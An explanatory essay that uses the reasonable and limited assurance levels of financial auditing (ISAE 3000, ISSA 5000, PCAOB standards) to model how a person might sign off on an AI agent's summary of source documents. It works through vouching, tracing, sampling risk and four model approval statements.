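# Assurance levels from financial auditing as a model for human sign-off on AI-derived content

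## What auditors mean by reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants use the word "assurance" for independent checking that lets people rely more on a statement someone else has made. Its two levels, reasonable and limited, differ in how much work the checker does and how the checker words the result. Accountants apply them to half-year accounts, emissions figures and statements of legal compliance, among other things. The levels also offer a way to think about human sign-off on text written by an AI system.

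Suppose an AI agent reads 60 documents and writes a summary of them containing 120 factual claims. A person looks at the summary and clicks "approve". The summary is derived content, meaning text that an AI system produces by summarising, rewriting or merging other material. It is a new statement, because a single claim in it may join a date from one document to a cause from another, a connection that appears in neither document. The agent also left out most of what it read, and a reader who finds no mention of a problem will tend to assume that the documents contain none. The people who wrote the 60 documents vouched, at most, for their own sentences, so nobody has vouched for the summary until the person approves it.

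The click is a sign-off, meaning a named person's recorded approval of content before anyone uses or publishes it. People who rely on the summary will want to know what the approver checked. The approver may have compared all 120 claims with the documents, compared ten, or read the text once for tone, and the record looks the same in each case. The difference matters because of two familiar failings: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and rubber-stamping, which is approving without examining the substance.

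### The parts of an assurance engagement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt, has a general standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised), for checking information other than historical accounts. National bodies publish their own editions, such as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2015, updated July 2022).

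The main definitions are in paragraph 12. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner (the person or firm doing the checking) gathers evidence to express a conclusion that is meant to raise other people's confidence in a piece of information. A check that a company commissions purely to reassure itself therefore falls outside the definition.

A company's emissions report illustrates these roles. The emissions are the underlying subject matter, and the company is the responsible party because it is answerable for them. Someone, often the company itself, measures the emissions and publishes a figure. The practitioner checks that figure for the intended users, the investors and lenders who will read it. Under ISAE 3000, whoever measured the emissions needs a reasonable basis for the figure before the practitioner arrives, and can't rely on the outside check in place of their own processes.

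Criteria are the benchmarks for judging whether the figure is right, and different criteria can give different answers about the same facts. One company might judge customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolved, another by repeat purchases within three months. The practitioner has to establish that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to readers. These requirements are the same for limited and reasonable assurance. For the 120-claim summary, two possible criteria are "at least one document supports each claim" and "no document contradicts any claim", and the summary could meet one but not the other.

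Practitioners judge evidence by its quantity (sufficiency) and quality (appropriateness), and they must weigh evidence that contradicts the information as well as evidence that supports it. They look for material misstatements, which are errors or omissions large enough to affect the decisions of people relying on the information. A summary made of 120 accurate claims could still contain a material misstatement if the agent left out a finding that would have changed a reader's decision. Materiality depends on what readers need, so it is the same at both levels of assurance, but a practitioner giving limited assurance does less work to find misstatements.

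The engagement ends with a written report that states the level of assurance, the criteria, who is responsible for what, a summary of the work and a conclusion. The report is signed and dated no earlier than the day the practitioner had obtained the evidence. Practitioners may use a symbol, such as a badge on a website, only if the written report is readily available with it; a hyperlink is enough. A bare "approve" mark on an agent's summary, with no report available, would not meet that rule at either level of assurance.

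### The two levels side by side

Both levels are defined by engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. The term doesn't cover the practitioner's own exposure to lawsuits or bad publicity. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces engagement risk to an acceptably low level, while in a limited assurance engagement the remaining risk is higher but still acceptable in the circumstances. The risk almost never reaches zero at either level, because practitioners test selectively, rely on judgement, and mostly work with evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive.

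Paragraphs 46 to 49 and 69 of ISAE 3000, and the guidance attached to them, set out the practical consequences. The IAASB printed many of the requirements in those paragraphs in two columns.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the subject | Enough to identify areas where a material misstatement is likely to arise | Enough to identify and assess the risks of material misstatement |
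| How the information came about | The practitioner considers the preparation process and may simply ask about it | The practitioner evaluates the design of relevant controls and finds out, by more than asking, whether they are in place |
| Tests of whether controls work | Less emphasis, often none | Compulsory if the practitioner is counting on the controls, or if other procedures alone cannot supply enough evidence |
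| Items and procedures | Fewer items or fewer procedures, with more weight on inquiries and broad comparisons | More items and more kinds of procedure, with comparisons precise enough to identify material misstatements |
| When something looks wrong | Further procedures until the practitioner can settle the matter | A revised risk assessment and a changed plan of work |
| Account of the work in the report | Ordinarily more detailed, with a statement that the assurance is substantially lower | An informative summary |
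| Conclusion | Whether anything came to the practitioner's attention that suggests a material misstatement | A positive opinion |

In auditing, a control is a check inside the organisation that prepares the information. At a company, it might be a rule that a second employee compares the typed meter readings with the meters. In the 60-document case, it might be a program that compares each claim with the passage the agent cites for it. A practitioner giving limited assurance could take the program into account when deciding where to look, without testing whether it works. A practitioner giving reasonable assurance who meant to rely on the program would have to obtain evidence that it catches bad citations.

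The broad comparisons in the table are what accountants call analytical procedures, which compare a figure with what one would expect from last year, the industry or a related number. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner works out an expectation precise enough to expose a material error. For limited assurance, it can be enough to check that a trend moves in the expected direction, and the practitioner may use quarterly data where reasonable assurance would call for monthly data. If a figure looks odd, a practitioner giving limited assurance may be able to deal with it by asking the company and considering whether the answer fits what the practitioner already knows.

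Neither column contains a sample size because the practitioner decides how many items to examine. According to ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, limited assurance ordinarily involves different or fewer tests than reasonable assurance, or smaller samples for the same tests. The practitioner giving limited assurance may also concentrate on the parts of a report where errors are likely. Even if there are no such parts, the practitioner must still do enough testing to provide a meaningful level of assurance.

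Limited assurance is most demanding once a problem appears. A practitioner who comes to believe that the information may be materially wrong must keep gathering evidence until they can conclude either that the matter probably does not make the information materially wrong or that it does. In one example from the ISAE 3000 guidance, materiality is 10,000 units and the practitioner suspects an error of 100, so more work is generally unnecessary. In another, the criteria allow an error rate of 10 per cent and a test finds 9 per cent. More work may well be needed even though this is within the limit, because the true rate could easily exceed 10 per cent. By the same standard, an approver who checked 12 claims in the agent's summary and found one unsupported could not just correct it and approve the summary, unless there were good grounds for thinking that the other 108 claims were sound.

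The two levels also differ in how the conclusion is worded. A reasonable assurance conclusion might read: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." For limited assurance, the practitioner writes that, based on the procedures performed and the evidence obtained, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the entity has not complied. In ICAEW's *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024), Gill Spaul of the accounting network Crowe Global points out that even a reasonable assurance opinion on a sustainability report means only that the company has reported appropriately, not that it is especially green. A company that failed to collect its data can still report appropriately by saying so.

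A weakness of the negative form is that someone who checks less will notice fewer problems. Someone who opened none of the 60 documents could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention. One of two rules that guard against this concerns the summary of work. In a limited assurance report, the practitioner ordinarily describes the procedures in more detail than in a reasonable assurance report, because the conclusion is hard to interpret without them. The practitioner may also list procedures that were not carried out but that a reader would have expected at the higher level. The description must be objective, which means it can't be so short that it becomes ambiguous, or be "overstated or embellished".

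The other is a minimum standard for the work itself. The practitioner has to plan for a level of assurance that is "meaningful", which under paragraph 12 means likely to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". A practitioner who has too little evidence cannot use the negative wording, even if nothing suspicious has turned up. A glance therefore provides no assurance in this sense, not even limited assurance.

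### How much assurance is "limited"?

The IAASB puts no figure on either level. Under the guidance in ISAE 3000, the level of assurance is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification", and whether it is meaningful is a matter of professional judgement. The permitted range for limited assurance is very wide, from just above the point where the added confidence is clearly more than inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance.

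Where an engagement falls within the range depends on several things, including accepted practice for that kind of information and any particular tests the client has asked for. The factor most relevant to AI summaries is how serious the consequences would be for readers if the practitioner gave a clean conclusion on bad information. The more serious the consequences, the more assurance it takes to be meaningful to readers, and in some cases, according to ISAE 3000, only reasonable assurance will do. Readers' expectation that limited assurance will be quick and cheap pushes toward less assurance.

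Two limited assurance reports can contain the same conclusion but rest on very different amounts of work. Suppose one practitioner compared 25 of the 120 claims with the documents and another compared 100, each having decided that this was meaningful in the circumstances. Both could write that nothing had come to their attention. Because limited assurance covers such a range, ICAEW says it can be much more important for the practitioner to agree the scope in advance with the responsible party or the readers, and to describe the work in plain English. Readers may still not take in the description, and ICAEW's 2024 article begins by noting that people often misunderstand the difference between the levels.

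A practitioner can also give each aspect of a report its own conclusion at its own level of assurance. The figures might get reasonable assurance while the narrative around them gets limited assurance. An approver could treat the 120 claims the same way, checking the dosages or sums of money closely and the background more lightly.

### Services that give no assurance

Accountants also do a lot of work that doesn't end in an assurance conclusion, and paragraph 6 of ISAE 3000 excludes it from the standard. This work includes tax returns, consulting, and two services similar enough to assurance that a reader could confuse them with it.

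In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant carries out a list of checks agreed with the client and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. For the agent's summary, the report might read, "We compared claims 1 to 20 with the passages cited for them; 19 matched and claim 14 did not." The reader then decides whether the summary is reliable. An assurance practitioner, by contrast, chooses the procedures, is responsible for that choice, and may have to do more work if something unexpected turns up. Someone who completes a fixed checklist is following instructions, and any gaps in it were determined by whoever wrote it.

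In a compilation, the accountant helps to prepare the information and gives no assurance on it. The accountant's work may well improve the information, but the reader gets no independent conclusion about whether it is right. Tidying an agent's prose, fixing the headings and then approving the text is much closer to compiling than to checking.

Both services are honest, and neither is inferior to the other. A report that lists 20 comparisons and their results may be more useful to a careful reader than a vague limited assurance conclusion. But readers can be misled if they mistake one service for the other, and a click labelled "approve" doesn't show them which was performed.

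### Qualifying, disclaiming and withdrawing

A practitioner who cannot give a clean conclusion has several alternatives, which are the same at both levels of assurance. The obstacle may be a material misstatement or a scope limitation, which is a shortage of evidence that arises when, for example, a client refuses access or someone accidentally destroys the files.

The practitioner's choice of conclusion depends on whether the effects of a problem are pervasive. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular parts of the information, affect a substantial proportion of it, or concern a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the rest. If the problem is material but not pervasive, the practitioner gives a qualified conclusion, which is a clean conclusion "except for" the matter in question. If a misstatement is both material and pervasive, the conclusion is adverse, meaning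 that the information as a whole does not meet the criteria. If evidence is missing and the possible effects are pervasive, the practitioner disclaims, or declines to give a conclusion. The practitioner may also withdraw from the engagement where the law permits it.

If six of the 60 documents would not open, an approver working by these rules could approve the summary except for the claims that rest on those six. If 40 would not open, the approver would probably have to disclaim a conclusion. If all the documents opened but the agent had misread them throughout, the conclusion would be adverse. The button in the example offers none of these options. An approver with a specific doubt about nine claims has to approve the text without recording the doubt, delay the whole text, or fix the nine claims and hope that no others need fixing.

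Under ISAE 3000, if a client proposes terms so restrictive that the practitioner expects to issue a disclaimer, the practitioner must turn down the engagement unless the law compels acceptance. The practitioner may not agree to change the terms partway through without reasonable justification, and must still consider evidence obtained before the change. A practitioner who found a problem while working towards reasonable assurance therefore could not easily avoid it by switching to limited assurance.

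Practitioners do less work for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance, but a problem they find is just as likely to require a qualified opinion. Paul Winrow, a partner at the accounting firm Mazars, told ICAEW in 2024 that a practitioner would qualify a limited assurance opinion just as they would a reasonable assurance one. He expected many qualified opinions in the first years of Europe's new sustainability reporting rules.

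### Why there is a lower level

The limited assurance engagement that most accountants know is the review of a listed company's half-year accounts, and the case for doing less work is strongest there. ICAEW explains that the company's own auditor carries out the review, mainly by questioning management and comparing the figures with what last year's results and the industry average would suggest. These checks can support a conclusion because the auditor has recently audited the company in full, has tested its controls and knows how far to trust what its managers produce. They would be weak evidence about a company the auditor didn't know. The accounts also come from a double-entry system, which records every transaction twice, so many errors show up as a mismatch.

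ISAE 3000 (Revised), which took effect for reports dated from 15 December 2015, lets practitioners give limited assurance on almost any subject, including those that can lack much of what supports a review of financial accounts. ICAEW gives the example of a carbon footprint that one employee has calculated on a spreadsheet, backed by a file of notes. There is no double entry, and the controls may be immature. If nobody knows how the figure should change with output or fuel prices, comparing it with expectations reveals much less. Reviews of half-year accounts follow their own fairly prescriptive standard, whereas ISAE 3000 gives the preparer, the practitioner and the readers room to settle how much assurance they want.

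There are two reasons for accepting the lower level. Less new work is needed when somebody has done the work before, and some checking at a price people will pay may be better than none. The cost reason applies to any subject. The prior knowledge reason applies only where that knowledge exists, and with the agent's summary it usually will not, because the summary is new and the 60 documents may be new to the approver as well. An approver who had closely checked many earlier summaries by the same agent, from similar documents, would have something like the auditor's prior knowledge, at least until someone changed the model.

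### Current use: sustainability reports

Limited assurance has recently expanded most in company reports on environmental and social matters. The IAASB issued a dedicated standard for this work, ISSA 5000, in November 2024. According to the IAASB staff publication *Sustainability Assurance* (2025), the standard applies to information for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, or as at a specific date on or after that day. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the first report covered will be the one for 2027.

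A practitioner using ISSA 5000 needs only the IAASB's quality management standards and the profession's international code of ethics alongside it. ISSA 5000 also absorbs the older standard on greenhouse gas statements, according to the IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000* (2025). The IAASB designed ISSA 5000 for both accountants and other practitioners.

The September 2026 list in the IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* includes Australia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa and the United Kingdom as adopters of the standard or a local version. Australia's version already covers periods from January 2025. France, Spain, Austria and several other European countries are waiting for the European Commission to settle the rules for mandatory limited assurance.

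The European Union had planned to move from limited to reasonable assurance for sustainability information. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires large companies to publish this information and have an outside party check it. The Commission was to adopt standards for limited assurance by 1 October 2026. It also had the power to adopt standards for reasonable assurance by 1 October 2028, once it had assessed whether auditors and companies could manage the change.

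The EU dropped that second step in *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), part of the Omnibus I simplification package. The directive entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. The legislators said they wanted to avoid increasing companies' assurance costs. They also moved the deadline for the limited assurance standards to 1 July 2027 and narrowed the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million. The Commission, quoted in Sustainability Online's *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026), says the approach "keeps the requirement on companies proportionate" while the disclosures stay open to independent scrutiny.

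The legislators argued for a lighter review on cost alone, not on the grounds that readers could safely do with less assurance. Most of these companies have no long record of fully checked sustainability data for a lighter review to rely on. ISAE 3000 allows for cost but also ties the level of assurance to how a wrong conclusion would affect readers, whereas the directive's recital on reasonable assurance mentions only the expense to companies.

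In the meantime, European practitioners have non-binding guidelines from the CEAOB, the committee of the EU's national audit regulators. On 12 November 2026, the Commission opened a consultation on a draft limited assurance standard. The draft builds on the committee's advice and its proposed adjustments to an international standard, which the IAASB identifies as ISSA 5000. The consultation runs until 18 January 2027, according to *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

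## What a person approving an AI summary can vouch for

A practitioner checking a company's emissions report has a definite figure to test, published criteria to test it against, and a company that has already taken responsibility for the figure. Someone asked to approve an AI agent's summary of 60 documents may have only the text of the summary. The value of their approval depends on which claims they mean to vouch for and on the work that would justify vouching for each one.

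### Five things an approval might assert

Auditors face a version of this problem with company accounts, which make several claims at once. A line reading "inventory: $4 million" implies that the goods exist, the company owns them, $4 million is the right value and no goods are missing from the total. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of US listed companies, calls such claims assertions. *AS 1105* lists five categories of assertions, but auditors may use a different list if it lets them identify the kinds of error that could matter.

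An approval of an AI summary can also imply five things, though not the same five.

| Assertion | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Support | At least one document supports each claim | Go from the claim back to the document (vouching) |
| Completeness | The summary leaves out nothing material | Go from the document's findings forward to the summary (tracing) |
| Attribution | Each claim names the right document and the right speaker | Open the cited document and see who is speaking |
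| Source reliability | The documents are themselves genuine, current and correct | Find out where they came from and compare them with outside evidence |
| Version | Readers get the same text that the approver read | Compare version numbers or file fingerprints |

Support and attribution can fail separately. If document 12 supports a claim but the summary cites document 31, the claim is supported but misattributed. Changing or omitting the speaker does more harm. A supplier's letter stating that a part is safe might become a flat statement that the part is safe, or even a regulator's finding.

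An approver can rarely vouch that the documents are right, and auditors don't usually promise that much either. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3000, a practitioner may accept records as genuine unless there is reason to believe otherwise, but can't ignore a conflict between them. Suppose document 8 gives a failure rate of 2 per cent, document 41 gives 7 per cent, and the agent reported 2. An approver who opens only document 8 will find the claim fully supported, but one who has seen both must work out which figure is right and consider whether the agent has made similar choices elsewhere.

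An approver can easily check which version of a summary they read, but may lose track of it later. An agent can regenerate a text in seconds, and an approval attached only to a file name would carry over to the new text. A file fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, changes if a single character does. A practitioner has no duty to keep testing after the date of the report, and an approval could likewise name a version and lapse when the text changes.

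An approver doesn't have to assert all five. ISAE 3000 allows a conclusion on one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, although the report may need to make clear that it doesn't cover the whole subject. An approver could reasonably sign a statement that the documents support the claims and add that nobody has checked for omissions.

### Vouching and tracing

Becker's *Vouching Definition* defines vouching as going from the financial statements back to the supporting documents. Accountants sometimes use the word more loosely for any comparison of two items. To vouch for a claim in a summary, the approver finds the relevant passage in the source document and decides whether it supports the claim. This catches invented claims, wrong numbers and statements that have lost a "may" or a "not".

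The approver should open the source document. Many tools could display a short quotation beside each claim, but the agent picked the quotation, and the next sentence in the source may contradict it. Under the PCAOB's evidence standard, an auditor who uses company-produced information must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls over it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.

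Vouching can't find an omission, however thorough it is. An approver could check all 120 claims against their sources, find every one supported, and still not know that document 37 describes a fatal accident that the summary never mentions. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, similarly says that an auditor who samples recorded items will not detect the items that the company failed to record. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from the shipping documents and check whether each shipment led to a recorded sale.

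AccountingTools' *Tracing definition* describes tracing as following transactions from source documents forward into the accounting records to test completeness. To trace findings into the summary, an approver would pick a document, list the findings in it that readers would need, and only then look for them in the summary, so that the summary doesn't influence the list. But if the agent chose its 60 documents from an archive of 900, tracing from the 60 will never reveal that it passed over an important one. To find such an omission, the approver would have to start from the archive's index.

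There is some evidence that omissions are the larger problem. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected feedback from ten physicians who tried a tool that summarises patients' notes at UC San Diego Health. Two reviewers sorted the physicians' comments on 147 summaries and found 46 reports of missing information and five of false information. One physician noticed that a summary left out a patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, which was recorded in a note the tool had summarised. Another found a narrowed heart valve described as "severe" in a note but "moderate" in the summary.

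These counts include only what physicians noticed, so they don't give error rates. The tool also ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at a time, and current models may omit less. But Kahl and colleagues observe that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. If so, the physicians probably overlooked a larger share of the omissions than of the inventions. The physicians had to rate each summary as positive or negative, and they criticized some of the summaries they rated positive in their comments. If the hospital had kept only the ratings, it would have lost those criticisms.

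Tracing takes a long time, which makes full approval hard to achieve. Suppose an approver needs two minutes to vouch a claim and ten minutes to read a document. Vouching all 120 claims takes four hours, and tracing from all 60 documents takes ten. The approver has then read every document that the summary was supposed to save people from reading. An organisation that wants to save that time has to accept some risk of omissions, and it can be open about this by saying how many documents the approver read.

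### How much risk is left

ISAE 3000 divides engagement risk into three parts. Inherent risk is how prone the information is to material error before any checks. Control risk is the risk that the preparer's checks fail to prevent or catch such an error. Detection risk is the risk that the practitioner's procedures also miss it, and is the only part the practitioner directly influences.

Some auditors multiply the parts together when they plan their work:

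risk of approving a materially wrong summary = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In a hypothetical example, an agent writes 100 summaries, 40 of them with a material error, and an automated citation check catches half of those 40. The other 20 bad summaries reach the approver (0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20). If the organisation will tolerate a 5 per cent risk of approving a bad summary, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25 per cent, so the approver has to catch at least three-quarters of the bad summaries. If it will tolerate 15 per cent, detection risk can be as high as 75 per cent, and the approver needs to catch only a quarter.

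If 20 in every 100 summaries are bad, an approver who misses half of them leaves ten (0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10). That meets the 15 per cent target but is twice the 5 per cent one, so the same review could be good enough for one purpose and not for another.

The answer also depends heavily on the agent. Without the automated check, 40 bad summaries would reach the approver, who would approve 20 of them. An approver who doesn't know roughly how often the agent makes mistakes can't tell how much checking is enough.

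The sampling standard's version of the formula splits detection risk into two terms, one for broad comparisons and other tests, and one for detailed checks of a sample. For a summary, a broad comparison might be counting how many of the 60 documents it cites. If it cites 22, the approver would ask why it doesn't cite the other 38. If such comparisons expose 30 per cent of the remaining bad summaries, the detailed check can miss about 36 per cent of the rest, instead of 25 per cent, and still meet the 5 per cent target.

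A second approver also lowers the risk. If two people each miss half the errors, and do so independently, together they miss a quarter, which brings the risk down to exactly 5 per cent. But their misses may not be independent, because a mistake that reads smoothly enough to get past one careful person may well get past another. The automated check can also affect the approver's miss rate, because it removes the errors that are easiest for software to spot. If those are also the easiest for people, the approver is left with the hard ones, and the formula should use the miss rate on those.

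According to ISAE 3000, considering these risks is "a matter of professional judgment, rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". The PCAOB says its formula isn't meant to include every factor, though some auditors find it useful for planning. The 5 per cent risk in its worked table is only an illustration, and the 5 and 15 per cent targets above are also only illustrations. The formula is most useful for showing whether the risk rises or falls when the agent, the automated check or the approver gets better or worse.

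### How many claims to check

Suppose six of the 120 claims are wrong and the approver checks ten claims, chosen at random. The chance that the first is correct is 114 in 120. If it is, the chance for the second is 113 in 119, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.59, so the approver has a 59 per cent chance of seeing none of the six errors.

| Claims checked | Chance of missing all six errors if the approver recognises every error examined | The same if the approver recognises half | Chance that one particular claim is among those checked |
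|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 77% | 8% |
| 30 | 17% | 45% | 25% |
| 47 | 5% | 27% | 39% |
| 94 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 78% |
| 120 | 0% | 2% | 100% |

If six or more of a summary's claims are wrong, an approver who checks 47 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, assuming that the approver recognises errors on sight. Finding none is therefore evidence that fewer than six are wrong. The PCAOB gives a comparable example from tests of a company's controls. If the auditor can tolerate a failure rate of 5 per cent and finds no failures in a sample of 60, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5 per cent is acceptably low. If the sample contains two or more failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high.

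The sample hardly needs to grow with the length of the text. Checking about 60 of 12,000 claims gives the same assurance as checking 47 of 120. But a 5 per cent error rate in 12,000 claims means 600 wrong claims, which few readers would call tolerable.

Two unsupported claims in a sample of 47 suggest about five in the whole summary, so correcting only those two would leave about three. Auditors project sample errors onto the whole in this way and compare the result with the amount of error they can tolerate. They also keep a list of uncorrected errors, except clearly trivial ones, because several small errors can add up to a material one.

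The third column of the table matters most for AI text, because an approver may open the right document, read the right passage and still not see that "associated with" has become "caused by". If the approver recognises only half of the errors examined, the chance of missing all six in a 47-claim check rises from 5 to 27 per cent. The approver would have to check 94 claims to bring it back to 5 per cent. Catching at least one error is also a weak test of a check. Someone who checks all 120 claims and recognises half of the errors will almost certainly find at least one, feel that the check has worked, and on average approve a text that still contains three errors.

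What auditors call nonsampling risk includes the chance that an auditor examines a document and fails to recognise an error in it, under the wording of AS 2315 in force until 15 December 2026. The PCAOB's formula leaves this risk out because planning, supervision and the firm's quality controls are supposed to keep it negligible. Someone working alone through a queue of AI summaries has no supervisor and no firm with quality controls, so there is much less reason to leave the risk out.

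Random checks are also a poor way to find a single critical error. If one of the 120 claims gives a dose ten times too high, a random sample of 47 has only a 39 per cent chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would mean checking 114 claims. The PCAOB says auditors should individually examine any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk. The approver could check all 20 claims about doses and costs, then pick 27 at random from the other 100, which would cover every high-stakes claim and keep the total at 47.

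Under this plan, if all six errors are among the 100 lower-stakes claims, the chance of missing them all rises from 5 to 14 per cent. The approver also can't treat the 20 targeted claims as a sample of the rest, because under the evidence standard auditors can't project the results of targeted checks onto the whole. Even if all 20 doses are correct, the approver can't conclude anything from them about the history section.

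If a summary omits a crucial finding that appears in only one of the 60 documents, an approver who reads 15 of them has a one-in-four chance of opening that document, unless the approver can guess which documents matter most.

Software can compare all 120 claims with their sources, and the PCAOB says an auditor might examine every item when, for example, the procedure can be automated effectively. An approver who relies on such a tool is in much the same position as a practitioner who relies on an outside expert. ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, and the practitioner keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion. An expert who played a significant part in preparing the information may be too compromised to use. By that reasoning, asking the agent that wrote the summary whether the summary is accurate provides very little evidence.

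### Four model sign-off statements

An approver might sign one of four statements, modelled on the services accountants offer. Each requires different work, but all need a record that somebody else could follow. Under paragraph 79 of ISAE 3000, an experienced practitioner with no previous connection to the job should be able to understand from the record what the original practitioner did and when, what the results were, and how they reached the significant judgements.

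For no assurance:

> I corrected the spelling and layout of version 3 of this AI-generated summary. I did not compare it with the documents, and I give no assurance that it is accurate or complete.

The approver's work is whatever editing they did, and the record needs only the version, the date, the approver's name and the nature of the edits. US accountants already have to say plainly when they give no assurance. A compilation report must state that the accountant did not audit or review the accounts and provides no assurance on them, according to Caseware's *Compilation report checklist matrix required elements*. When an accountant only prepares accounts, every page must carry a notice that no assurance is provided, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A notice on every page would suit AI summaries well, since people copy paragraphs out of them.

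For listed checks only:

> I chose 47 of the 120 claims in version 3 at random and compared them with the original documents. The documents supported 45 of them, but not claims 18 and 92. I did not look for omissions, and I draw no conclusion about the summary as a whole.

An approver who checks selected claims in a summary against its source can report the result of each check and leave the conclusions to the reader. This is an agreed-upon procedures report, which New Zealand's standard, the XRB's *ISRS (NZ) 4400*, describes. The South African edition of the international standard, the IRBA's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)*, covers non-financial as well as financial subjects, so this kind of report isn't limited to accounts. The approver has to carry out exactly the checks described. The record would list the claim numbers, how the approver chose them, the passage consulted for each, and the result.

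For limited assurance:

> I checked version 3 of the summary against the original documents, covering all 20 claims about doses and costs and 27 of the other 100 claims, chosen at random. I also read 15 of the 60 documents and looked for their main findings in the summary. This is much less work than a positive opinion would require. Based on this work, nothing has come to my attention that causes me to believe that the summary misstates the documents, or omits anything from them, in a way that would affect the committee's decision. I did not check whether the documents are correct.

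Here the approver has to design the work. That means learning how the agent produced the summary, deciding where material errors are likely, checking those places both from summary to source (vouching) and from source to summary (tracing), and investigating further when something looks wrong. Tracing is required because ISAE 3000 counts omissions as misstatements. An approver who has only vouched can give a conclusion on whether the summary's claims are supported, but not on the summary as a whole. Besides the results, the record would include the reasons for choosing those claims and those 15 documents, and how the approver dealt with anything that contradicted the conclusion.

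For reasonable assurance:

> In my opinion, version 3 of this summary agrees with the 60 documents in all material respects and omits nothing from them that would affect the committee's decision, judged by the attached criteria. I did not check whether the documents are correct.

To sign this for a summary of any consequence, an approver would probably have to check all or nearly all of the claims against their sources and read most or all of the documents. The approver could test the automated citation check by giving it claims with known errors. A second reader would reduce the risk of reading an error without recognising it. The record would also include the test results, the second reader's name, and any disagreement between the two and how they settled it.

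Practitioners needn't keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking. They ordinarily finish assembling the file within 60 days of the report and keep it for at least five years. Anyone who changes the file later must record who made the change, when and why. For an AI summary, the file should also list the documents the agent received and name the model it ran on, because nobody could repeat the work without that information.

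### Does the analogy hold?

The most serious difficulty is independence. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner can't be the responsible party, the party that commissions the work, or an intended user of the report. The person approving an AI summary is often all three. For example, a policy analyst might ask an agent to summarise 60 documents, approve the summary, use it to write a briefing, and be responsible to a manager for what the briefing contains. Accountants wouldn't call the analyst's approval assurance, however carefully the analyst checked the summary.

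An analyst's approval of an AI summary that the analyst commissioned has about the same standing as a written representation from management. Written representations are signed statements that a company's managers give the practitioner, for example that the figures reflect all relevant matters. Practitioners treat them as necessary evidence but never as sufficient on their own. Similarly, the analyst's approval shows readers who takes responsibility for the summary, and it may reflect a good deal of work, but it isn't a review by a second person.

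ISAE 3000 allows for a direct engagement, in which the practitioner both measures the subject and reports on it, so preparing the information doesn't automatically disqualify someone. A consultant who uses an agent to summarise a client's documents for the client's lenders might fit, provided that somebody other than the consultant is responsible for the documents, commissions the work and relies on the result. The ethics code would still treat self-review (checking one's own work) as a threat that needs a safeguard. It also lists familiarity as a threat, which could apply to an approver who has passed 300 good summaries from the same agent and expects the next one to be good too.

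Closeness to the work also has advantages. Audit practitioners usually understand the subject less deeply than the responsible party does, while the analyst who commissioned a summary knows what question it was meant to answer. An outsider might check the claims against their sources just as well, but would be less likely to notice that the summary omits the one finding the minister cares about. Insiders should probably be allowed to approve summaries if they disclose their involvement. Adding "I commissioned this summary and will use it myself" to any of the four statements would tell readers that the approver is not independent.

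Under ISAE 3000, vague expectations such as "a good summary" or "looks right to me" are not suitable criteria. Criteria have to be reliable enough for different practitioners to reach reasonably consistent results. "A document supports each claim" comes fairly close, though people will argue over paraphrases. "Omits nothing material" is much harder to apply consistently, because two competent readers of the same 60 documents may disagree about what matters. The readers of the summary could help by agreeing in advance on a list of what it must include, such as every reported injury, every cost above a stated sum and every missed deadline. ISAE 3000 allows criteria written for a single job, and it is desirable for the users to acknowledge that those criteria suit the purpose.

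Volume and available time also differ. A company typically publishes one annual report a year, whereas an approver might receive eight summaries a day. That leaves an hour for each, enough to check 30 claims at two minutes apiece but not to do any tracing. According to the table, an approver who checks 30 random claims has a 17 per cent chance of missing all six errors, or 45 per cent if they recognise only half of the errors they come across. Some summaries may need only the no-assurance statement, and using it for them would free several hours for the more important ones.

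Some people in AI auditing think the accountants' model already fits well enough. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) argues that the logic of an audit lies in the relationship between a claim, the evidence for it and an independent opinion, whatever the claim is about. Brown thinks people working on AI assurance should stop reinventing rules on independence and reporting that ISAE 3000 already contains. Brown's company, BABL AI, sells audits of AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

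Brown's main example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance, after lobbying by BABL AI and others. Brown says the auditors could handle questions of procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because hardly any criteria existed and each firm had to develop its own.

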